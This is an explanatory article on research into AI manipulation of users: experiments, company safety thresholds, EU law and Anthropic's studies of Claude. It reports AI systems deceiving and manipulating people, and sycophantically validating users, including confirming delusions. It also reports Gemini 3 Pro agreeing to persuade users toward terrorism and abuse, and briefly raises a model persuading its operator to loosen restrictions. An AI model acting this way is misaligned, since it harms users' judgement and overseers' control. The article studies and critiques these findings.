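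Some of that disagreement may be due to the labellers. Experts reviewed a small sample of the hard cases, and the researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046 with the lay labellers. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge identifies the cues more consistently than lay people do. But 0.15 is also very low, so the results mainly show that there was little agreement about the hard cases.

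The difference between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is probably real despite this problem, because the same judge labelled both sets of conversations and the difference is large. The exact percentages are much less certain. The low rate in the simulated helpful conversations suggests that the judge rarely flags an ordinary reply by mistake, but a one-sided argument about policy contains more borderline sentences that it could mislabel.

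### Whether more cues meant more influence

In the policy studies, the chatbot with manipulative instructions used cues in more than three times as many replies as the other chatbot, but it was not significantly more successful on any of the four outcomes. Across all three subjects, the two chatbots differed significantly in only three of 12 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that using more cues does not necessarily make manipulation more successful, and that developers need to measure propensity and efficacy separately.

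That wording is suitably cautious, because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. In the published counts, beliefs about policy flipped about 3 or 4 percentage points more often with the manipulative instructions, but the data are compatible with anything from 3 points less often to nearly 10 points more often. The chatbot with manipulative instructions also did at least as well as the other in all 12 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, since the same people contributed to several of them, but the pattern fits a small extra effect better than no effect. All three significant differences were in finance and health, where the team did not count cues.

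Akbulut and colleagues also tested whether individual cues in the policy conversations correlated with what people did afterwards. People exposed to appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to change their beliefs and to act as the chatbot wanted. Maligning others and casting doubt on a person's surroundings were associated with more belief change. The team published these corrected results after finding an error in how it had filtered the data. It did not adjust for the number of correlations it tested, so one or two may be due to chance.

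A correlation of this kind can arise even if a cue has no effect. Suppose a chatbot talks to 100 stubborn people, of whom 20 percent will change their minds whatever it says, and 100 easygoing people, of whom 60 percent will. It appeals to fear with 40 of the stubborn people and 10 of the easygoing ones. Of these 50 people, 14 change their minds (8 stubborn and 6 easygoing), which is 28 percent. Of the other 150, 66 do, which is 44 percent. Fear appears to backfire even though it had no effect. To find out whether it does backfire, researchers would have to decide at random which conversations included it.

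The result about doubt could also reflect fair criticism, because the team's definition of this cue covers raising questions about information from the media or other people, even fair ones. A chatbot that points out a real weakness in a newspaper's cost estimate may therefore be flagged for manipulation when it has given someone a good reason to change their mind. In the simulated conversations where the model was only helping, few cues appeared, but a higher share of them were of this kind.

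### What is left of double impact

El-Sayed and colleagues claimed that reducing manipulation would have a "double impact" because it would also prevent many harmful outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues wrote that if manipulative cues and outcomes were closely linked, developers could count a model's cues before release to predict its effect on people, without running a large human experiment.

The results are evidence against judging safety by the cue count. Compared with the chatbot given manipulative instructions, the goal-only chatbot had a share of policy replies with a cue that was about 70 percent lower, but its advantage over the cards in flipping beliefs was still about four-fifths as large. A developer who relied on the count would have greatly overestimated the improvement in safety. If appeals to fear and guilt do put people off, training a model to avoid them could even make it more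 persuasive.

The experiment had no right answers, so it could not test the claim itself, which is about whether people choose well. Neither side of the debate over high-speed rail was correct, and the funds and supplements involved trade-offs that reasonable people could weigh differently. Double impact could still be true of the quality of decisions, but it isn't safe to assume that fewer cues will lead to fewer bad outcomes. If manipulation is wrong in itself, developers would still have a reason to remove the cues.

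### Whether the experiment measured manipulation

No group in the experiment talked to a chatbot that argued openly and used only sound evidence. The goal-only chatbot came closest, since 91 percent of its policy replies contained none of the eight cues, but it concealed its aim. When a chatbot changed more minds than the cards did, the reason could have been manipulation, good arguments, or both. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because people may have responded to honest persuasion as well as to manipulative cues. They also cite earlier experiments in which the amount of factual information increased chatbots' persuasiveness more than personalisation did.

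The cards add to the uncertainty because participants could not ask questions about what they read. A person who discusses two funds for at least five exchanges may learn more than one who reads six cards, and may change their allocation because they now understand the funds. Akbulut and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for the large effects in finance. If this is right, some of the changes that the experiment uses as a proxy for outcome harm came from learning. The cards were also one-sided, so the odds ratios measure a chatbot's effect compared with biased written material, not with no information at all.

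A third chatbot that argued for the same side, but used accurate evidence and stated its aim at the start, would have helped with both problems. Comparing it with the cards would have shown the effect of conversation and argument, and comparing it with the other two chatbots would have shown what concealment and manipulative cues add. The team had already written prompts for a chatbot that simply helps people decide, but used it only with simulated users.

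The cue counts cover only public policy because the researchers had checked the judge only on policy conversations. They were right not to apply an untested judge to finance and health. But manipulative instructions made a significant difference in those two subjects, so cue counts are missing where cues might have mattered most.

Finally, efficacy includes any change towards the chatbot's side, good or bad, mainly because it would be unethical for researchers to cause real harm in order to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues add that they wanted to detect harms too small to be called significant, and that small effects on individuals could add up across a society. These are good reasons not to wait for serious injuries, but they don't show that a change of mind about railways is harmful. King's announcement defines harmful manipulation as exploiting people's vulnerabilities "to trick people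 into making harmful choices", but the experiment could not distinguish harmful choices from harmless ones.

It is also unclear whether participants knew what was happening. Those in the policy and finance studies gave the chatbots average scores between 3.5 and 3.7 out of 5 for balance, and similar or slightly higher scores for making it their main priority to help the user decide well. A chatbot with a hidden, one-sided goal fits neither description. The ratings suggest that many people missed the slant, but they were not asked directly whether they had noticed a hidden aim.

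King calls the published materials the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation in the real world, but that claim is less reliable than King's own warning that behaviour in a laboratory does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Other researchers can use the materials to run the studies on other models and add the missing comparisons. Google DeepMind plans to extend its own tests to audio, video, images and models that act on a user's behalf, and is looking for an ethical way to study deeply held beliefs.

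### A smaller experiment with a neutral chatbot

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, had two features that Google DeepMind's lacked. Its 233 participants faced decisions in which one option was better than the others, and its control group talked to a neutral chatbot. Each person worked through three imaginary situations. Some concerned purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. A bad purchase might be a product that probably didn't exist, one over budget, or one with a low price but a costly subscription. People rated four options, talked to a version of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

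A neutral version of the chatbot tried to help. A second version had the hidden goal of steering people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics. In the emotional situations, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8 percent of cases with the neutral chatbot, 42.3 percent with the hidden goal alone, and 41.5 percent with the goal and the tactics. For purchases, people made harmful switches in about 60 percent of cases with either manipulative version. The figure for the neutral chatbot is 35.8 percent in the paper's summary and 28.3 percent in its results section, but both are much lower than the figures for the manipulative versions.

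Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to do harm, without sophisticated tactics. This agrees with Akbulut and colleagues' finding that manipulative instructions often added little. But even the chatbot without the list of tactics was told to manipulate users. Its prompt awarded it 100 points for getting the user to choose the target option and told it to consider weaknesses linked to the user's personality before choosing a strategy. With roughly 40 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a moderate effect of the list.

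The results show that people chose worse after talking to a manipulative chatbot than after talking to a neutral, helpful one, which Google DeepMind's experiment could not show. For purchases, 31.7 percent of decisions moved to the best option with the neutral chatbot, compared with 5.3 and 4.4 percent with the two manipulative ones. Double impact predicts this kind of harm. However, both manipulative chatbots always recommended a bad option, so the results don't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of the recommendation. An honest chatbot arguing for the overpriced fitness tracker might also have led some people to buy it.

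GPT-4o mostly picked pleasant tactics from the list. It most often tried to make the user feel good, in 29.8 percent of replies about purchases and 45.8 percent of replies about emotional problems. It used guilt trips in 2.4 and 5.1 percent, respectively. Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues would cover the guilt trips but not most of the rest.

Cruder tactics may also be easier to notice. Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants whether the chatbot had an ulterior motive, but some mentioned one in their comments. In the purchase situations, 13.2 percent did so after talking to the chatbot with only a hidden goal, and 28.9 percent after talking to the one that also had the list. If people resist manipulation once they notice it, that could help explain why appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less influence in Google DeepMind's experiment, though neither team tested this.

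## When manipulation counts as a severe risk: company thresholds and EU rules

The largest AI companies publish rules for the dangers they consider most severe, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks. The rules describe which abilities would make a model dangerous, how the company tests for them, and what it will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list of these dangers in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its list. European Union law bans some uses of manipulation and requires developers of the most capable models to assess severe risks, which can include manipulation.

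### Google DeepMind's critical level

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) was the first to include manipulation. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm if the company took no precautions. In the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the new manipulation level "builds on and operationalizes" the company's research on the mechanisms of manipulation. The company's risk analysis for Gemini 3 Pro starts from the 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues.

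Version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), came out in April 2026 and kept the definition unchanged. It was still the latest version in August, according to the model card Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). A model reaches the critical level if three things are true:

- Its manipulative capabilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior".
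- It can do this in "identified high stakes contexts" over the course of people's interactions with it.
- The reasonable result is additional expected harm "at severe scale".

"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm accounts for probability, so a small chance of a disaster can count as much as a smaller harm that is nearly certain. The framework doesn't name the contexts or put a number on "substantially" or "severe". Both versions label the level exploratory and warn that it may change substantially, because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage.

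The definition also leaves out how the model changes people's minds. It refers to "manipulative capabilities", but the framework never explains what makes a capability manipulative. The glossary in version 3.1 describes harmful manipulation only as misuse of such capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), which covered version 3.0, called this a new category "for persuasiveness", which fits the definition's wording better than the official name does.

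A model could therefore reach the level through rational persuasion, and the best recent evidence on what makes models persuasive suggests this is realistic. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their issues and prepared in advance. They were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. The advantage seemed to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and length.

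Providing more information doesn't mean the information is accurate, so this doesn't show that the AI systems persuaded people rationally. But a model that persuaded people with true and relevant facts would pass the first part of Google DeepMind's test as easily as one that frightened or deceived them. El-Sayed and colleagues would say that only the second model caused process harm.

There is a good argument for ignoring the method. Suppose a model could persuade thousands of people to stop taking a heart medicine by accurately describing its side effects. The deaths would be as severe as if it had lied, so a threshold meant to prevent mass harm should cover both cases. But a threshold that ignores the method no longer identifies manipulation, and only its last part, about harm, distinguishes a dangerous persuasive model from a useful one.

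That last part is hard to apply because the same ability can serve either purpose. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. Several leading models substantially raised or lowered belief, depending on which side they argued, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative.

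It is also unclear how to use results like these to estimate severe harm. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that leading models now out-persuade experts in studies, but argues that there is no sign of this in the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This is a fair challenge to treating a large experimental effect as a forecast, but it is weaker as reassurance, because a covert campaign in private chats would leave little public trace. The gap may exist because researchers pay people to talk about politics, while a campaign has to find people willing to do so.

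### Manipulation as misuse

Google DeepMind classifies harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, together with cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The framework defines misuse as harm by "threat actors" who use a model's critical capabilities, so the manipulator is someone outside the company who directs the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) keeps this classification.

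It leaves out the case that worried Kenton and colleagues in 2021, in which training a model on people's approval unintentionally teaches it to manipulate them. It also doesn't fit a developer that trains a chatbot to keep people talking, because a developer is unlikely to count as a threat actor in its own framework. The framework has a separate part on misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' wishes. Its lowest threshold there depends on whether a model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control. A model that talked its operator into loosening its restrictions might count as getting around oversight, but the definition doesn't mention persuasion.

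Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and for misalignment, but not for manipulation. If a model could talk large numbers of people into loans they would regret, without causing harm at a severe scale, the framework would require no action. Google DeepMind says its other safety practices cover risks below the framework's thresholds, and that it may add tracked levels for more risks later.

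### Why the security recommendation is light

For each critical level, Google DeepMind recommends how strongly to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can remove the safeguards. The company rates protection on a scale from RAND, an American research institute, with higher numbers meaning stronger protection.

Version 3.0 recommended level 2 for manipulation. Version 3.1 raised this to "2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. These include background checks for staff with sensitive access and a round-the-clock team to respond to intrusions. The framework recommends the same level for cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, and level 3 or 4 for models that could greatly accelerate or automate AI research.

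Google DeepMind does not recommend stronger security for manipulation because it thinks the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. It adds that stronger security would slow down its own work. It gives the same reasons in both versions, even though the recommended security level rose between them.

The point about social defences has some experimental support. Costello and colleagues found that correcting people afterwards reversed the effect of a model that had promoted a conspiracy theory. But the researchers knew whom the model had misled and what it had told them. Slow harm leaves more time to respond only if somebody notices it, and a fact-checker who can answer a false advertisement that everyone sees cannot answer a million private conversations that each make a different argument.

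*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, welcomes the stronger security standard and the tracked levels. It calls the new governance section thin and objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders. This matters particularly for manipulation because the definition leaves so much to judgement.

### What the Gemini reports found

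Google DeepMind tests new models against "alert thresholds", which it sets a little below the critical levels so that it has time to prepare. In the reports below, no model reached the alert threshold for manipulation.

| Model | Date of report | Result for harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | More effective than written arguments on most measures, but not significantly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro |
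| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Highest odds ratio for belief change 3.6, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Some ability to influence people in one-to-one conversations |

The Gemini 3 Pro test was a smaller version of the experiment that Akbulut and colleagues published in 2026. It had 610 participants in the UK. For each model, Google DeepMind compared 421 people who talked to a chatbot with 189 who read cards. The chatbot was told to persuade people and could use manipulative techniques. Google DeepMind then decided whether the model was near the critical level, based mainly on the model's efficacy.

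The company also measured propensity and found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when the prompt asked for persuasion and when it only asked the model to help someone decide. The increase had little effect on the verdict because the framework covers capabilities and so focuses on outcome harm. The list of cues came from research on process harm, but a model could use guilt and fear twice as often without getting any closer to the critical level.

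The highest odds ratio in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) is 3.6. If 20 percent of people changed their minds after reading the cards, that ratio would mean that about 47 percent did so after talking to the chatbot. That is a large difference, but the result was still below the alert threshold. The company gives no figure for the threshold in either report, so outsiders cannot tell how close the model came to it.

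The highest ratio also depends on what the company chooses to test. Akbulut and colleagues' larger experiment also used Gemini 3 Pro, and its highest ratio for beliefs was 4.76 in finance and 2.10 in public policy. The Gemini 3 Pro report measured behaviour by petitions and donations, which the larger experiment used only for policy. A model could pass in one subject and come much closer to the threshold in another.

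The model card for Gemini 3.7 Flash cautions that tests may not bring out a model's full abilities and that people could misuse a model on a large scale if it had no safeguards. The model did reach the alert thresholds for cyber attacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and came with updated safeguards in those two areas.

### Whether a model will try

Three months after the Gemini 3 Pro report, researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, published a test with a much more alarming result. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) told models to persuade a user of a given claim and checked whether they tried. The claims ranged from harmless opinions, such as that cake is better than pie, to support for terrorism, torture and the sexual abuse of children.

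On indisputably harmful topics, Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade about 90 percent of the time at a low reasoning setting. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 35 percent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stayed below 10 percent. The researchers needed no special trick to get around Gemini's safeguards. Their prompt described the task as a research study and urged the model to persuade as if its life depended on it, but the rate was still 75 percent without those two sentences.

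More reasoning greatly reduced how often Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on these topics, to about 25 percent of the time at the high setting. It made almost no difference to the other two models, which were already near zero. Rates also rose and fell sharply between successive Gemini releases, and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro, so the result is a poor guide to Google's newer models. It does show that a company can release a model that complies with requests its competitors' models almost always refuse.

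According to Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro, outside testers tried about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as radicalisation and harm to democracy and found a low rate of overtly harmful replies. That rate may depend on the kind of request. Kowal and colleagues point out that leading models refuse virtually every direct request for help with a serious crime, but many comply when asked to persuade someone else to commit it.

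Kowal and colleagues measured willingness, not the capability that the critical level is about. To see how the two combine, suppose people make 1,000 requests to each of two models, and each request a model accepts leads to a conversation with one person.

| | Requests accepted | People convinced per conversation | People convinced | People convinced if the model never refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
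| Willing but weak model | 90% | 2% | 18 | 20 |
| Reluctant but strong model | 5% | 40% | 20 | 400 |

Two models can do about the same damage while their safeguards hold, but the more capable one becomes far more dangerous if somebody steals the weights and removes the refusals. This is why Google DeepMind defines its critical levels by what a model could do without safeguards. But most people who misuse a model will use the public version, where the refusals matter a great deal. A report that a model has not reached the critical level gives no information about those refusals.

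Willingness also differs from propensity. A model can argue for an atrocity in calm, reasoned language that contains none of the eight manipulative cues, and a model that refuses to promote terrorism may still use guilt to keep a customer. Kowal and colleagues describe their result as consistent with Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 3 Pro used more cues than its predecessor, but either result could have occurred without the other.

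Kowal and colleagues also dispute Google DeepMind's conclusion that it saw no evidence that the more frequent cues made Gemini 3 Pro more effective. They argue that the average odds of belief change roughly doubled between the two models, and that the test had too few participants to establish a difference. This criticism is fair, but their own conclusion that Gemini 3 Pro was most likely the more effective persuader relies on the same imprecise figures.

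Refusals can be effective when a company builds them into a model. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. Instructing other models to use only accurate information made them much less successful at promoting conspiracy theories. Such an instruction helps when the developer controls it, but someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will leave it out.

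### OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion

OpenAI's equivalent of Google DeepMind's framework is its Preparedness Framework. The first version, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four categories of severe risk, and OpenAI rated several models, including GPT-4o, as medium risk for persuasion. The April 2025 revision dropped the category. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself.

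The revision set stricter conditions for tracking a risk. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. OpenAI defines "severe" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company concluded that persuasion did not meet these conditions. It said it would address the risk through its rules for model behavior, its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of people who use them for covert influence operations.

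The last condition is probably the hardest for persuasion to meet, since public opinion does not change instantly and the change is not obviously permanent. Google DeepMind made a similar judgement about speed, but used it to justify moderate security rather than to leave persuasion out. A framework that covers only sudden harm will miss harm that builds up over months, however large. But OpenAI's approach has the advantage of examining how people use its products, which a test before release cannot show.

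Ten days after publishing the revision, OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. Keeping the persuasion category would probably not have prevented this, because the old tests measured things like whether a model could argue more persuasively than people on an internet forum or talk another model into handing over money, and none measured flattery. OpenAI has since added pre-release tests for sycophancy and for users' emotional reliance on a model, but it includes them in its ordinary safety checks and does not treat either problem as a severe risk.

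Other developers do assess manipulation as a severe risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports tests for it under the company's own risk framework, alongside cybersecurity and weapons. OpenAI's framework no longer tracks manipulation, but the company has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation as a risk that signatories must assess.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

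The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans certain uses of AI in Article 5. The first two bans concern manipulation. They apply to anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system, so they can cover both the developer of a model and a company that builds a product on it.

For the first ban to apply, all of the following must be true:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
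2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

In a hypothetical case, a lender's chatbot falsely tells a man that his bank will freeze his account at midnight unless he takes out a loan. He would otherwise have compared offers, but he signs at once and falls into debt he cannot repay. The chatbot has deceived him, impaired his ability to decide, changed his decision and caused financial harm. If the loan had been cheap and he had needed it anyway, the ban would probably not apply, even though the lie was the same.

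The ban thus requires both process harm and outcome harm. It is narrower than the 2024 definition by El-Sayed and colleagues, which requires only damage to someone's decision-making. A model could reach Google DeepMind's critical level with sound arguments, but Article 5 does not prohibit persuading people with accurate information, even if the resulting harm is severe. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself manipulative.

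It is harder to say whose purpose counts. The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must have meant to manipulate, but the effect alone satisfies the second condition, and the preamble explains that nobody has to intend the harm. In its guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission interprets the ban broadly and accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it, for instance from its training data or because such techniques exploit human feedback. Kenton and colleagues described this problem in 2021, and Williams and colleagues later produced it in simulations. The guidelines help courts and authorities interpret the Act but do not bind the courts.

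The second ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must also materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it need not use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. A chatbot that used only true statements to press a destitute person into a ruinous contract could fall under this ban. Such conduct is close to what philosophers call exploitation, which El-Sayed and colleagues set aside. Loneliness or a recent bereavement does not obviously count as a social or economic situation, although either could make someone easier to influence.

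### The code of practice

Besides the rules on particular practices in Article 5, the Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come from what such models can do. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet this requirement. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show by other means that it complies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

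Under the code, signatories must always assess four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of human control. The table compares the code's description of manipulation with the two bans.

| | Techniques | Harm | Whose purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5, first ban | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive | Significant harm to a person or group, through a distorted decision | An aim or an effect is enough |
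| Article 5, second ban | Any that exploit age, disability or a social or economic situation | Significant harm, through distorted behaviour | An aim or an effect is enough |
| Code of practice | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Distorted beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers | "Strategic" distortion, by an unspecified party |

The code lists persuasion separately from deception, so it could cover a model that relies on sound arguments, as Google DeepMind's critical level could. But it also uses the word "distortion", which is an odd word for a belief someone adopted for good reasons. Its particular concerns include long conversations and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect. El-Sayed and colleagues left hiddenness out of their definition, but the code treats it as making the risk worse.

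The mention of powerful decision-makers is useful because manipulating one of them could do more harm than slightly shifting the opinions of a million people. Google DeepMind's definition might cover such people under "high stakes contexts", but an experiment with hundreds of members of the public provides little evidence about whether a model could influence a finance minister or a general.

A signatory must decide in advance how much risk it will accept, test its model, add safeguards where needed, and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. Each company proposes its own limit for manipulation, as the code sets no numerical one, so the same model could be acceptable under one company's framework but not another's.

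### Enforcement

The Article 5 bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the rules on penalties since 2 August 2025. A company that breaks a ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement, which started slowly because many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for appointing them.

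A case under the first ban would also be hard to prove. An authority would have to show that the technique changed a decision and that the decision was likely to cause significant harm. In a single conversation, nobody can observe what the person would have decided without the technique. Records of many conversations, or an experiment with a control group, would be better evidence, but the company usually holds the records.

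The AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Their developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but under the Act's timetable the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply. Signatories to the code give the AI Office their full risk reports, but they have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

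## Anthropic's studies of how Claude affects users' judgement

AI companies are best placed to gather the evidence that a manipulation case would need, and in 2026 Anthropic published two studies of how its chatbot, Claude, influences people. Sharma, McCain and colleagues, in *Who's in Charge?*, classified 1.5 million conversations. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested how far professional analysts follow an AI agent's advice. Both teams asked whether people who use Claude still judge for themselves, and neither set out to count manipulative acts.

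The disempowerment study combines the ethics and safety traditions differently from Google DeepMind's work. Two of the four people who wrote it, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", a safety scenario in which people lose influence over the economy and culture as AI systems take over their roles. But the four researchers apply an ethical standard to each conversation, asking whether a person's judgements and actions are authentic, meaning true to her own values. They compare this standard to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's approach to treating patients.

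### A definition without a manipulator

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentic, or her actions do not fit her values. They consider a conversation with an AI disempowering to the extent that it moves her in any of these directions. They use "values" to mean principles that guide someone across many situations, rather than passing preferences.

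Suppose a woman tells Claude that her sister forgot her birthday, and asks what kind of person does that. Claude replies that the sister is clearly a narcissist, advises the woman to break off contact, and writes a message for her to send. The diagnosis may give her a false belief, since Claude has heard only one side of one incident. The advice may replace her own view of what she owes her family. If she sends the message unchanged and it is harsher than she means to be, her action does not express her values.

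The woman in this example asked for Claude's influence, and nobody needs to have intended, hidden or gained from it. A reviewer using El-Sayed and colleagues' 2024 definition would search Claude's reply for an exploited bias or a misrepresented fact. A reviewer using the disempowerment study's definition also has to look at the woman's side of the conversation and at how much of the decision she handed over. That definition therefore includes cases that a search for manipulation would miss, such as someone who sends Claude's words to a partner forty times without changing any of them. However, it describes what has happened to the user without identifying a wrongdoer or settling whether the model, the company or the user should have acted differently.

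Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on her values. For example, someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered in their sense. They also do not count deferring to someone else as disempowering in itself.

A transcript rarely reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. They compare this to a doctor's position. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what she understands about her own health, which creates the potential for disempowerment, but a good doctor does not disempower anyone. The analogy is fair, but it also exposes a gap, because disempowerment is defined by whether an action fits a person's values, while the ratings for action largely measure how much she delegates. A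 man who hates writing and is happy to let Claude write his apologies could score highly even though he is getting what he wants.

### Classifying conversations that nobody reads

The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models read conversations and people see only summaries. They applied it to conversations that ordinary users had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The analysis had four stages:

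1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded conversations with nothing relevant in them, such as purely technical work. It also discarded those in which the user had malicious aims, because Claude should not empower people to carry them out.
2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining conversations for distortion of beliefs, value judgements and actions, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. It used the same scale for four "amplifying factors": treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, for instance during a personal crisis.
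3. The larger model described the relevant behaviour in each conversation.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations.

"Severe" has a demanding definition. For beliefs, it means that Claude confirms a delusion or makes something up. For value judgements, it means that the user systematically leaves moral questions to Claude. For actions, it means that the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life to Claude.

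To check the method, Sharma and colleagues compared the models' ratings with people's on an evaluation set. More than 95 percent of the models' ratings were within one level of the human rating, and the first stage kept almost 90 percent of the conversations it should have kept. The first figure is limited evidence of accuracy, because a model that rated every moderate case severe would still be within one level on the four-level scale.

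Small errors also matter a great deal when the thing counted is rare. Suppose 760 of a million conversations are truly severe, and the classifier finds them all but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the others. It would add about 500 false cases, so about 40 percent of the conversations it labelled severe would not be. Sharma and colleagues accept that their classifiers make mistakes and that some summaries did not match the conversations perfectly. They present the results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates, which seems right. Comparisons between subjects are more reliable than the rates themselves if the classifier makes similar mistakes in each subject.

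### How often it happened

Severe cases were rare. The table also shows how often conversations contained signs that the distortion had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

| Kind of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | None detected |
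| Actions | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 | 0.018% |

A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases daily at the rate for beliefs. This assumes that the chatbot and its users resemble Claude and its users, but Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ considerably between companies.

About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with about 5 percent each for health and society, and less than 1 percent for software development, which made up some 40 percent of all use. The rate rose with each of the amplifying factors. Among conversations with some potential for disempowerment, signs that it had occurred were most strongly associated with attachment and with treating Claude as an authority. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. These are correlations,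 and a person in crisis may be easier to influence or may bring questions that are harder to answer without influencing her.

Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through sycophantic validation, followed by false precision, meaning exact answers to questions that nobody can answer exactly. It rarely invented claims outright. In one group of conversations, Claude told users that their suspicions of organised surveillance were "CONFIRMED", and they came back with larger suspicions. Most such conversations escalated in this way. Conversations about value judgements were steadier, with users repeatedly asking who was right and Claude delivering verdicts on partners, relatives and colleagues. When the distortion involved actions, Claude typically wrote a complete script for a message or a plan, which the user accepted unchanged, though some users later told Claude that the message "wasn't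 me".

One group of users asked Claude for romantic messages, and its advice included tactics for psychologically manipulating the recipients. Sharma and colleagues considered how this affected the senders' independence but left the effects on recipients to future research.

### Why users liked these conversations

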